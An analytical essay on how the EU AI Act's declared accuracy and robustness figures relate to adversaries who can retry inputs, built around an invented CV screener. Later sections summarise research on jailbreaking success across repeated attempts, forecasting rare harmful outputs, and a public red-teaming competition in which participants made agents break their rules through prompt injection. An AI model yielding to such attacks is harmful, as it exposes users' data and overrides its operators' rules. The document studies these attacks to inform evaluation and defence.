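# What declared accuracy and robustness levels mean when users can search for failing inputs

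## What providers must declare, and which systems can be searched for failures

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems with few or no duties, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems, which can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone who puts a high-risk system on the market must tell the buyer what accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect. Robustness is how well the system copes with errors, faults and unusual inputs, and cybersecurity is how well it withstands attack.

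A declared accuracy figure normally comes from a test in which the company runs the system on a set of examples and counts the mistakes. The figure describes how the system performs on examples like those. But some systems face people who profit from a mistake and can keep trying inputs until they find one that causes it. A buyer may learn fairly little from the figure about how the system performs against those people.

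### High-risk systems and the people around them

A system is high-risk under the AI Act in either of two cases. In the first, it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment before sale. In the second, its use is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of that list, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers recruitment systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

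An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but it is unlikely to help the seller of a CV screener. The European Commission says the exception does not cover a job-agency system that ranks candidates, because the ranking directly affects whom the agency refers to employers. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Employment Spotlight* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer cannot change the classification just by adding a human reviewer.

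The Act divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The definitions are in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In recruitment, the employer is the deployer, and a job applicant is neither deployer nor provider. The figures for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity belong in the instructions for use, which are the information the provider gives the deployer about what the system is for and how to use it properly.

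Most of these requirements are broad, and the EU leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but must then describe in detail how they met the requirements. For now they have little choice but to do this. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author has since updated.

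### Where the Act requires figures

The duties are scattered over several provisions, and it helps to take them in the order in which a provider would meet them.

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. A metric is a measure, such as the share of decisions that are correct. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a pass mark expressed as a rate, such as wrongly accepting at most 3% of unsuitable applicants. Setting the mark in advance keeps the provider from choosing one to fit the results. The mark must suit the system's intended purpose, but Article 9(8) does not set a number or require the provider to show the mark to the deployer.

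The results then go into the technical documentation, a file that lets authorities and outside assessors check compliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, this file must contain the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with signed and dated test reports. It must also state the overall accuracy the provider expects, the accuracy for particular groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system, and why the metrics are appropriate. For cybersecurity, the annex expressly requires only a description of the measures in place, although a general phrase about metrics for "other relevant requirements" might also cover it.

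Paragraph 3 of *Article 15* in the European Commission's edition requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". It doesn't mention robustness or cybersecurity, which is odd because the article's title and first paragraph treat all three together. Under Article 15(3) alone, a provider would have to give the deployer only the accuracy levels and metrics.

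In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, paragraph 3(b) requires the instructions to give the level of accuracy, "including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity", against which the provider has tested and validated the system "and which can be expected". The instructions must also name any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. Because of the awkward punctuation, "its metrics" seems to belong to accuracy only, so a provider could argue that a description in words is enough for robustness and cybersecurity. But the end of the same sentence makes clear that the provider must tell the deployer what level of all three to expect.

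A tested level is a past result, whereas an expected level is a forecast about use. The two match as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test, but they can differ when people start choosing inputs for the effect they produce. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers to an expected level of performance and urges providers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements" when communicating it. How high the level must be is a separate question. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, and lawyers can argue at length over the meaning of that word and of "resilient" in Article 15(5).

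A *declared level* is a figure for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity that the provider states in the instructions for use. It is different from the similarly named EU declaration of conformity. *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up that declaration for each high-risk system and keep it available to national authorities for ten years. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. *Annex V*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists its contents: the names of the system and the provider, a statement that the system conforms to the Act, references to any standards used, a signature and a few other formal items. These include no accuracy or robustness figure, so an employer can't learn from the declaration how often a CV screener errs.

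### When the duties start

Providers do not have to meet any of these duties yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), that delays them, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities. For the uses in Annex III, which include CV screening, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028.

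If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never significantly redesigned could therefore stay in use for years without any declared level. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

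The amendment did not alter the wording of Articles 13 and 15. Its list of changes goes from Article 11 straight to Article 17, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no insertion or deletion in either text. Article 9(8) is also as it was. Two of the new rules do affect Article 15 from outside:

- Under Article 42(3), a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. On its wording this does not remove the duty in Article 13 to tell the deployer what cybersecurity to expect.
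- Under Article 2(13), the Commission must specify where providers of some Annex I systems can be excused from parts of Articles 9 to 15, because product law already protects people at least as well. Recruitment software falls under Annex III, so this rule does not touch it.

### Systems that can be searched for failures

The Act has no category for systems that people can probe. Article 15(5) comes closest, requiring resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The same paragraph requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. But whether anyone can find such inputs depends on where and how the system operates, and the Act gives no test for that.

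A system is *adversarially searchable* if a person can vary the input, try again, and observe the result, and stands to gain from a failure. The same person, or people working together, must meet all four conditions. Otherwise the definition would cover every system, since somebody gains from almost any failure. For example, a saboteur who wants a hospital's software to fail but cannot get an input into it is not searching it.

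Observation is perhaps the least obvious of the four. Someone who never learns the results can still try twenty inputs, but this is only repetition. To search, they must be able to see which change helped and build on it.

| System | Can someone vary the input? | Can that person try again? | Does that person see the result? | Does that person gain from a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, in full | Often |
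| CV screener | Yes | Yes, over many vacancies | Partly, and late | Yes |
| Tumour detector in a hospital | Hardly | Rarely | Usually only through a doctor | Normally not |
| Wear sensor in a factory | Seldom on purpose | Yes | Yes | Normally not |

Chatbots are easy to search for failures. A user who wants text that the operator has tried to block can keep rephrasing the request, using each reply to judge how close the last attempt came. But being a general chatbot does not by itself make a system high-risk, so one of the easiest kinds of system to search may have no declared accuracy or robustness level.

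Applicants can search the CV screener for failures, though with some difficulty. They can easily reword a CV. An employer may accept only one application per vacancy, but they can apply for other vacancies, and several employers may use the same product. They learn only whether they were invited or rejected, perhaps weeks later, and a recruiter may have overruled the software. One applicant would therefore learn slowly, but a CV-writing firm with several hundred clients would learn much faster because it could compare which versions got through.

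A tumour detector in an ordinary hospital does not meet the conditions for searchability. Its mistakes come from difficult scans, the patient cannot alter the scan, and neither patient nor doctor wants the tumour missed. But if an insurer used the same detector to check claims, and paid clinics for treating whatever it confirmed, a dishonest clinic could edit an image, submit it, see whether the claim went through and submit another. All four conditions would then hold, although nobody had changed the model. Searchability therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and a provider can usually judge it in advance because the Act's definition of "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use.

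Factory sensors differ in a similar way. One kind listens to a bearing and predicts when the bearing will wear out. Heat and dust vary its input all day, but nobody is trying to make it fail, because the staff want the prediction to be right. If the sensor serves only to optimise performance and its failure would endanger nobody, it is also not a safety component under the amended Article 6. Another kind stops a press when a hand comes near. Workers paid by the piece may find, by trying, where a strip of tape keeps the press running. That system is searchable, and it is a safety component because its failure endangers people. Even so, Articles 13 and 15 will not apply to it directly if it is part of a machine. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into a part of Annex I where requirements come mainly through product law, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery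 Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### An invented CV screener

In a hypothetical example, a provider sells a CV screener that either passes an applicant on to a recruiter or rejects the application. Before sale, the provider tests it on 10,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 are known to be suitable for the job and 5,000 are known to be unsuitable. The screener wrongly rejects 200 of the suitable applicants and wrongly passes 100 of the unsuitable ones.

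That leaves 4,800 correct passes and 4,900 correct rejections. The accuracy is 9,700 out of 10,000, or 97%. The *false-pass rate*, the share of unsuitable applicants whom the screener passes, is 100 out of 5,000, or 2%. The *false-reject rate*, the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects, is 200 out of 5,000, or 4%. If the provider set a maximum false-pass rate of 3% before the test, as Article 9(8) would allow, the screener meets that limit, and the provider can state 97% in the instructions for use as the declared level of accuracy.

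The 97% combines two kinds of mistake that matter to different people. A suitable applicant whom the screener wrongly rejected may well reword the CV and try again, but if that works, it corrects a mistake. An unsuitable applicant who wants an interview benefits from a mistake, so the 2% is the relevant figure for that applicant. It comes from a test in which each applicant sent only one CV, so nobody reworded theirs and tried again after a rejection.

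## Average-case figures: what a stated accuracy level measures

The 97% and the 2% in the CV example are both average-case figures. An *average-case figure* is the share of failures on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and accuracy is the same thing counted from the other side. A distribution describes which inputs turn up and how often, such as all applications for office jobs at Belgian firms in 2026. Call the distribution D, an application x, the correct decision y and the screener's decision f(x). Then:

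average error = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn at random from D

A screener's average error is defined only for a specified distribution of inputs, D. The same screener may be wrong on 3% of applications for office jobs and 9% of applications for nursing jobs, and each figure would be its correct average error for that group of applications.

Nobody can calculate the average error exactly, since D includes applications that have not been written yet. The provider therefore draws n cases from D, counts the k cases the system gets wrong, and uses k/n as an estimate. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe test error as the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the distribution behind the test set. "Unbiased" means that the estimates from many such tests would average to the true error rate on that distribution,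 though not necessarily on any other.

### How precise the estimate is

Another 5,000 unsuitable applicants would have given a slightly different count, perhaps 93 wrong passes or 108. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) set out the usual way to express this uncertainty in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of applicants tested. For the false-pass rate this is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. If the provider repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The upper end is below the provider's 3% limit, so the provider probably didn't meet the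 limit by luck.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but CVs may not be. Suppose the 5,000 unsuitable CVs came from 500 templates, ten from each, and the screener always gives CVs from the same template the same result. The test then has only 500 independent cases, and the interval widens to about 0.8% to 3.2%, so it no longer falls entirely within the limit.

The usual 95% intervals are also less reliable for small tests. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, though the choice makes little difference with 5,000 cases.

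The usual formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. The observed failure rate is then 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval shrinks to a point, as though the provider had proved that failures never happen. Statisticians instead use the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n tests without a failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A system with no failures in 300 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000, the provider would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

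Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that no trial has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such studies, recommends first checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Likewise, if none of the test CVs contained keywords in invisible white text, the absence of failures of that kind is not evidence that the screener handles such CVs correctly. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, extends the rule to subgroups. If the test included only 60 suitable applicants over the age of 55 and the screener rejected none of them, its false-reject rate for that group could still be 5%. The review also warns that the bound can make a rare side effect look more frequent than it is, so 3/n is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate.

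### One screener, several headline figures

The provider also chooses which metric to report. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the common ones in technical specification TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). For the screener, *precision* is the share of passed applicants who are suitable. *Recall* is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener passes, and *specificity* is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it rejects. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and *balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity.

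Half of the applicants in the provider's test were suitable, which is rare for a real vacancy. Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer and only 200 are suitable. If the screener's false-pass rate stays at 2% and its false-reject rate at 4%, it passes 192 suitable applicants and 196 unsuitable ones.

| Metric | Provider's test, 50% suitable | Employer's applicants, 2% suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 98.0% |
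| Precision | 98.0% | 49.5% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| F1 score | 97.0% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rises by a point while precision falls by half. More than half of the people the recruiter now sees are unsuitable, although the screener is just as good as before at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. A program that rejected everyone would have an accuracy of 98.0% here, slightly higher than the screener's 97.96%. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy alone can be inappropriate for this reason. Balanced accuracy would give that program only 50%, but the screener's balanced accuracy is 97% in both columns, so it doesn't reflect the fall in precision.

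An overall rate can also hide a bad result for one group. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 suitable applicants in the test have foreign degrees, and the screener wrongly rejects 80 of them. The false-reject rate is then 16% for this group and under 3% for everyone else, but still 4% overall. The group's rate is also less certain because the group is small, with an interval from about 13% to 19%.

Applicants cannot easily change where they took their degree, but some groups are open to anyone. For example, any applicant can copy phrases from the job advertisement into their CV in an evening. Say that 250 of the 5,000 unsuitable applicants did this, and that the screener wrongly passed 50 of those 250. The false-pass rate is then 20% for those who copied and about 1% for those who didn't, which average to 2% overall, the rate that the provider measured.

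### What the accuracy standards specify

TS 4213 covers how to run the test as well as what to count. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Test data "shall" not overlap with the training data, and developers "shall" not use information from the test set to tune the model. But the specification says only that test data "should" be representative of the intended use. It also warns about less obvious leaks. If recordings of the same speaker appear in both the training and the test data, a model can recognise the speaker instead of learning the accent, and its accuracy will look too high. A CV screener's measured accuracy could be inflated in the same way if someone applied twice and the two applications were split between the training and test data.

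ISO and IEC plan to replace TS 4213 with a full international standard, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, whose current draft dates from July 2026. The new standard adds recommendation tasks, which may suit products that rank candidates rather than pass or reject them.

The most detailed European document on accuracy is the draft prEN 18281, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent it out for comment in March 2026 and plans to publish it in March 2027. It covers images and video, so it would apply to the tumour detector but not to the CV screener. It refers to ISO/IEC 4213 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. It also requires users to apply balanced accuracy or another established remedy when data are unbalanced.

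In the draft's scope clause, CEN calls such metrics "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and says that they do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting. A provider that followed this standard and then advertised its accuracy figure as a promise about all future use would contradict it. CEN and its sister body CENELEC are also preparing an accuracy standard for every sector, as Part 4 of their *AI trustworthiness framework*. TS 4213 and prEN 18281 cover methods of measurement, and neither is meant to set a pass mark like those in some Chinese rules.

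### Robustness can be an average too

A provider can measure robustness in much the same way as accuracy, by altering the test inputs at random and counting the errors again. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced two collections of altered photographs for this purpose. It measures *corruption robustness* as the average accuracy over a set of common image defects, which is meant to approximate how often each defect occurs in reality. A second measure tracks whether the model's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly.

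For the CV screener, the provider could add random typing errors, scramble the layout as a bad scan would, and report the accuracy on the result. It could also test the screener on applicants from another country or another year. In each case a new distribution takes the place of D, and the result is still an average-case figure. (ISO and IEC have a separate series, 24029, on the robustness of neural networks.)

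Such a test is useful for a factory sensor in heat and dust, but random noise is a poor model of a person searching for a failure. Suppose an applicant could reword a rejected CV in 1,000 ways, only one of which gets through. Random rewording fails 999 times out of 1,000, so the screener is 99.9% robust for this CV under this test. That figure is an average over all the rewordings, but an applicant who finds the one that works can use it every time. Gilmer and colleagues cite experimental findings that random changes affect a model's output less than changes designed to mislead it, and that training on random changes gives less protection.

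Random changes to an input can be an effective attack when someone can try many and keep one that works. The same paper describes an attack on a model for reading handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes to the pixels. The researchers drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model's inner workings. The median number of tries before the model made an error was six.

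*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise called probabilistic robustness, in which the system must withstand most changes to an input but may fail on a small proportion. Its argument is that training against the worst possible change makes models too conservative and less accurate. The compromise is reasonable when the changes come from weather or worn equipment, but much less so for the screener, because an applicant would be looking for the few changes that make it fail.

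### From 97% in the test to 97% in use

An employer who reads "accuracy: 97%" will probably expect 97% of the screener's decisions to be right. That conclusion needs at least six premises:

1. **The labels are correct.** The applicants marked as suitable really were suitable, and not merely the ones whom earlier recruiters happened to like.
2. **The test was new to the model.** No test CV, and no near-copy of one, was in the training data.
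3. **The sample represents its distribution.** It is large and varied enough for the result to hold beyond the 10,000 applicants in it.
4. **The employer's applicants resemble those in the test.** This includes the proportion who are suitable.
5. **The system is the same.** The employer uses the version that the provider tested, with the same settings.
6. **The inputs do not depend on the system's decisions.** Applicants write their CVs without reacting to what the screener has accepted or rejected.

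*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. As a result, the report notes, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

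A careful provider can do something about the first five premises by checking labels, removing duplicates, enlarging the sample, testing on each employer's past applicants and controlling versions. But the sixth fails when people choose inputs after seeing results. Suppose applicants learn that copying the job advertisement helps, and half of all unsuitable applicants start to do it. If the screener still passes 20% of such CVs and 1% of the others, its false-pass rate rises from 2% to more than 10%, even though the model has not changed and a repeat of the original test would still give 2%.

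A fresh test set containing the new CVs helps only for a while. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the order in which attacker and defender move. If the attacker's method does not depend on the model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. There is no such distribution to sample when the method depends on the model. In the CV case, the provider could retrain the screener to ignore copied phrases, but applicants would then try other wordings on the new version, which the new accuracy figure would not cover.

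### Resubmitting a known error

The simplest way to exploit an average-case figure is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope that the system gets one wrong, or to keep submitting them until it does. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. Every system with a test error above zero is open to it, unless some rule outside the model prevents it. They add that many defences against small, malicious changes increase the ordinary test error and so make this attack easier. They illustrate the attack with pictures from Twitter, including ones of a granola bar and a traffic cone, that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. The people who posted them presumably had no special expertise.

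Applicants can also reuse an error that has already happened. The screener wrongly passed 100 unsuitable applicants in its test, and it will wrongly pass others in use. One who gets an interview invitation can send the same CV to another employer that uses the same product. If the screener gives the same answer to the same CV, the chance of a wrong pass is 100%, not 2%. The applicant can also lend the CV to friends, who need to change only the name and dates. In practice, the requirements of each vacancy may change the answer, and an employer may notice identical CVs under different names.

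This variant is relevant to a disagreement within the paper. The main text argues that a model that errs on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, objects in a separate passage that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easy they are to find, how reliably they repeat and whether other models share them. His point seems right for the screener. Two products could both have a false-pass rate of 2%, one because of scattered errors and the other because it passes every CV that names a certain university. The second is far easier to exploit, even though the declared accuracy would be the same for both.

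Goodfellow suggests choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the screener. If a share *a* of unsuitable applicants send a CV that always gets through, and the rest behave as in the test, then:

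false-pass rate in use = (1 − a) × 2% + a × 100%

The rate reaches the provider's 3% limit when *a* is only about 1%. The provider cannot learn *a* from the test set, because *a* depends on how many applicants know of such a CV and are willing to use it.

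## How repeated search turns a low error rate into a likely failure

The forecast for *a* starts from applicants who already have a CV that always gets through, but someone may need many tries to find that CV first. The screener's 2% false-pass rate comes from a test with one try per applicant, so an employer can't use it alone to predict what happens after fifty tries.

### The chance of at least one failure in n tries

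Let *p* be the chance that a single try makes the system fail. The system then handles one try correctly with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and all have the same chance, it handles all n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Success within n attempts* is the probability that an attacker causes at least one failure in n tries:

success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a dishonest CV-writing firm invents unsuitable candidates whose CVs resemble those in the provider's test, and sends one application for each. Every application is a new draw from the distribution on which the 2% was measured, so p is 0.02. The chance that the screener rejects 50 such applications in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the firm has about a 64% chance of getting at least one candidate through. That chance passes 50% at 35 applications and 95% at 149.

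A lower error rate delays this failure. If the false-pass rate were 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 50 applications passes would be only about 5%, and the firm would need to send about 1,000 to raise it to 63%. For any small false-pass rate p, the chance of at least one pass reaches roughly 63% after 1/p tries, so a rate twenty times lower requires twenty times as many tries. Sending that many job applications is a serious obstacle, but a user can easily send that many messages to a chatbot.

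The rule of three follows from the same formula. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate someone who makes 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of finding a failure. So passing every test gives little assurance against people who can make as many tries as the provider ran tests.

### One average, very different outcomes

The 64% figure assumes every try has the same 2% chance of success, but real applicants are unlikely to be so alike. Suppose the screener wrongly passes 2% of unsuitable applicants because of where they studied, however they word their CVs, and always rejects the other 98%. Then 2% get through whether each applicant tries once or 50 times. The provider's original test would give a false-pass rate of 2% in this case too.

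Many cases lie in between. The table shows the share of unsuitable applicants who get through at least once for three screeners with the same average error rate.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every applicant | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% for a tenth of applicants, 0% for the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one applicant in fifty, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

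A provider that tests one CV per applicant can't tell these three screeners apart. To do so, it would have to submit several versions of each applicant's CV and calculate a rate for each applicant.

The top row is the highest possible result for applicants who retry blindly, meaning that each try is independent of earlier ones. An applicant's chance of succeeding at least once in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, rises steeply at first as the chance per try, p, increases, and then flattens. With 50 tries, raising p from 0% to 2% adds 64 percentage points to that applicant's chance of success, while raising it from 98% to 100% adds almost nothing. Evening out unequal chances per try without changing their average therefore raises the overall success rate, which is highest when everyone has the same chance. Formally, the second derivative, −n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is never positive, so the curve is concave,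 and Jensen's inequality puts the average success rate at or below that of an applicant with the average chance per try.

Retrying can't lower anyone's chance of getting a false pass, so a declared false-pass rate of 2% could mean anything from a 2% to a 64% chance of at least one false pass after 50 blind tries.

### Tries that build on earlier results

An applicant who learns from rejections can do better than the 64%. Suppose there are exactly 50 ways to word a CV and only one gets through, so every applicant has a 2% chance on the first try. Someone who picks a wording at random each time, sometimes repeating one, has about a 64% chance of succeeding within 50 tries. Someone who crosses off each rejected wording is certain to succeed by the fiftieth try.

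Users can find a failing input in far fewer tries if they see a score instead of only pass or fail. Suppose a CV contains ten places where the applicant can choose between two phrases, which gives 1,024 versions, and only one version gets through. Eleven random tries would succeed about 1% of the time. But if the applicant sees a score that rises with each right phrase, eleven tries are always enough. The first gives a starting score, and the other ten test whether changing each phrase raises it. Any average over the 1,024 versions is the same in both cases, because the only difference is what the screener shows the applicant.

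This is why observation is one of the four conditions for an adversarially searchable system. The CV screener in the example gives only an invitation or a rejection. If its provider added a "match score" to help applicants improve, the screener would become much easier to search, even though its decisions would stay the same. Attackers can do better still with an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

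### Why success often grows as a power law

Researchers who give language models many attempts at each task have measured how success grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examine two sets of such results. One comes from models solving 128 mathematical problems. The other comes from *jailbreaking*, getting a model to give answers that its developer has trained it to refuse, with 159 harmful requests. In both, the average success after k attempts mostly followed a power law:

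−log(average success) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. When success is near 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of tasks on which every attempt has failed so far.

This was puzzling, because for a single task the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ makes that share shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline on each individual task. The slower decline appeared only in the average, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, and those that remain after many attempts have a tiny chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of tasks with per-attempt chance p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero.

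Suppose unsuitable applicants' chances of getting past the CV screener are spread evenly from 0% to 4% per try, so that the average is still 2%. This density is flat, so b is 1 and doubling the number of tries should halve the share of applicants who have never got through. That share is 12.4% after 200 blind tries each, 6.2% after 400 and 3.1% after 800. If every applicant had the same 2% chance, it would be only 0.03% after 400.

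The power law has exceptions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, fell to repeated attacks faster than any power law would predict because attackers could break it on every request within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no hard cases to slow the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that small tests can mislead. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, the true chance of success per attempt may still be anywhere from zero to around 1%, so a forecast that assumes such requests can never be broken will overestimate robustness. They instead fit a curve to the whole range of chances, which cut the relative error in b by about a factor of ten on artificial data with a known answer.

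### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

A provider may also want to know how bad the worst input will be when the system handles a hundred times as many inputs as the test included. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this from a small test. The method starts with the chance that a given query produces an unwanted answer, called its elicitation probability. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looks harmless after one answer can still have an elicitation probability of, say, 0.5%.

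If n queries have chances p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one unwanted answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the attempts formula, except that the chance of failure can differ between tries. Most of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest chances of failure, and a small test probably misses the most dangerous of them. Jones and colleagues therefore use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each query's chance of failure, p, into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of queries above it falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

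A simplified version of the same idea applies to a screener that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and passes those with at least 90. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 unsuitable CVs, one in 10 scores at least 60, one in 100 at least 70, and one in 1,000 at least 80. None passes, so the measured false-pass rate is zero. But the share of CVs that reach a given score falls tenfold with each extra 10 points. If this pattern continues, one in 10,000 will reach 90, and an employer with 10,000 unsuitable applicants should expect to pass about one of them by mistake.

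Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write the queries, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the results from up to 90,000. Their forecasts of the chance that the single worst query would succeed were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a provider because they give false reassurance.

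A factor of ten is a wide margin, so such a forecast is better for deciding whether to investigate further than for stating a number in the instructions for use. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and they did not test how accurate the forecasts are in that case. The method can therefore help a provider predict rare failures among many ordinary applicants, but it is much less informative about one applicant who learns from rejections.

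### When one person finds the input and others use it

The analysis so far assumes that each applicant searches alone. If applicants share what they find, n is their combined number of tries, and a screener can lose the protection it gets from differences among applicants.

Take the screener that always passes one unsuitable applicant in fifty and always rejects the others. Applicants who keep their results to themselves gain nothing by retrying. But a group of fifty again has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one person whose CV gets through, and if the others copy that CV, all fifty may get through. For a group of 200, the chance is 98%. When applicants copy a successful CV, the group's false-pass rate is either zero or close to 100%, and hardly ever near the declared 2%.

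This makes a failure's *transferability* important. Transferability is how often an input that defeats one system or works for one person also works elsewhere. A CV that gets through for only one vacancy is of little use to other people, but one that gets through for every employer using the same product could spread through an online forum in a day.

### What happened when thousands of people searched

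The largest body of evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. They are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker supplies text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts this text in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a document. A CV screener built on a language model would face the same risk because it reads documents written by people who want a particular result.

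*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models break their own rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by revealing another patient's records. Participants saw the results at once and could keep refining their attacks. An automated judge made the first decision on each attempt, and human experts heard appeals.

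Participants in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Counted by user session, the success rate was 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Counted by rule, it was 100%, because participants got every model to break every rule they tested it on. A developer could truthfully quote the 3.4% figure, but only the 100% figure shows whether a determined group eventually succeeded.

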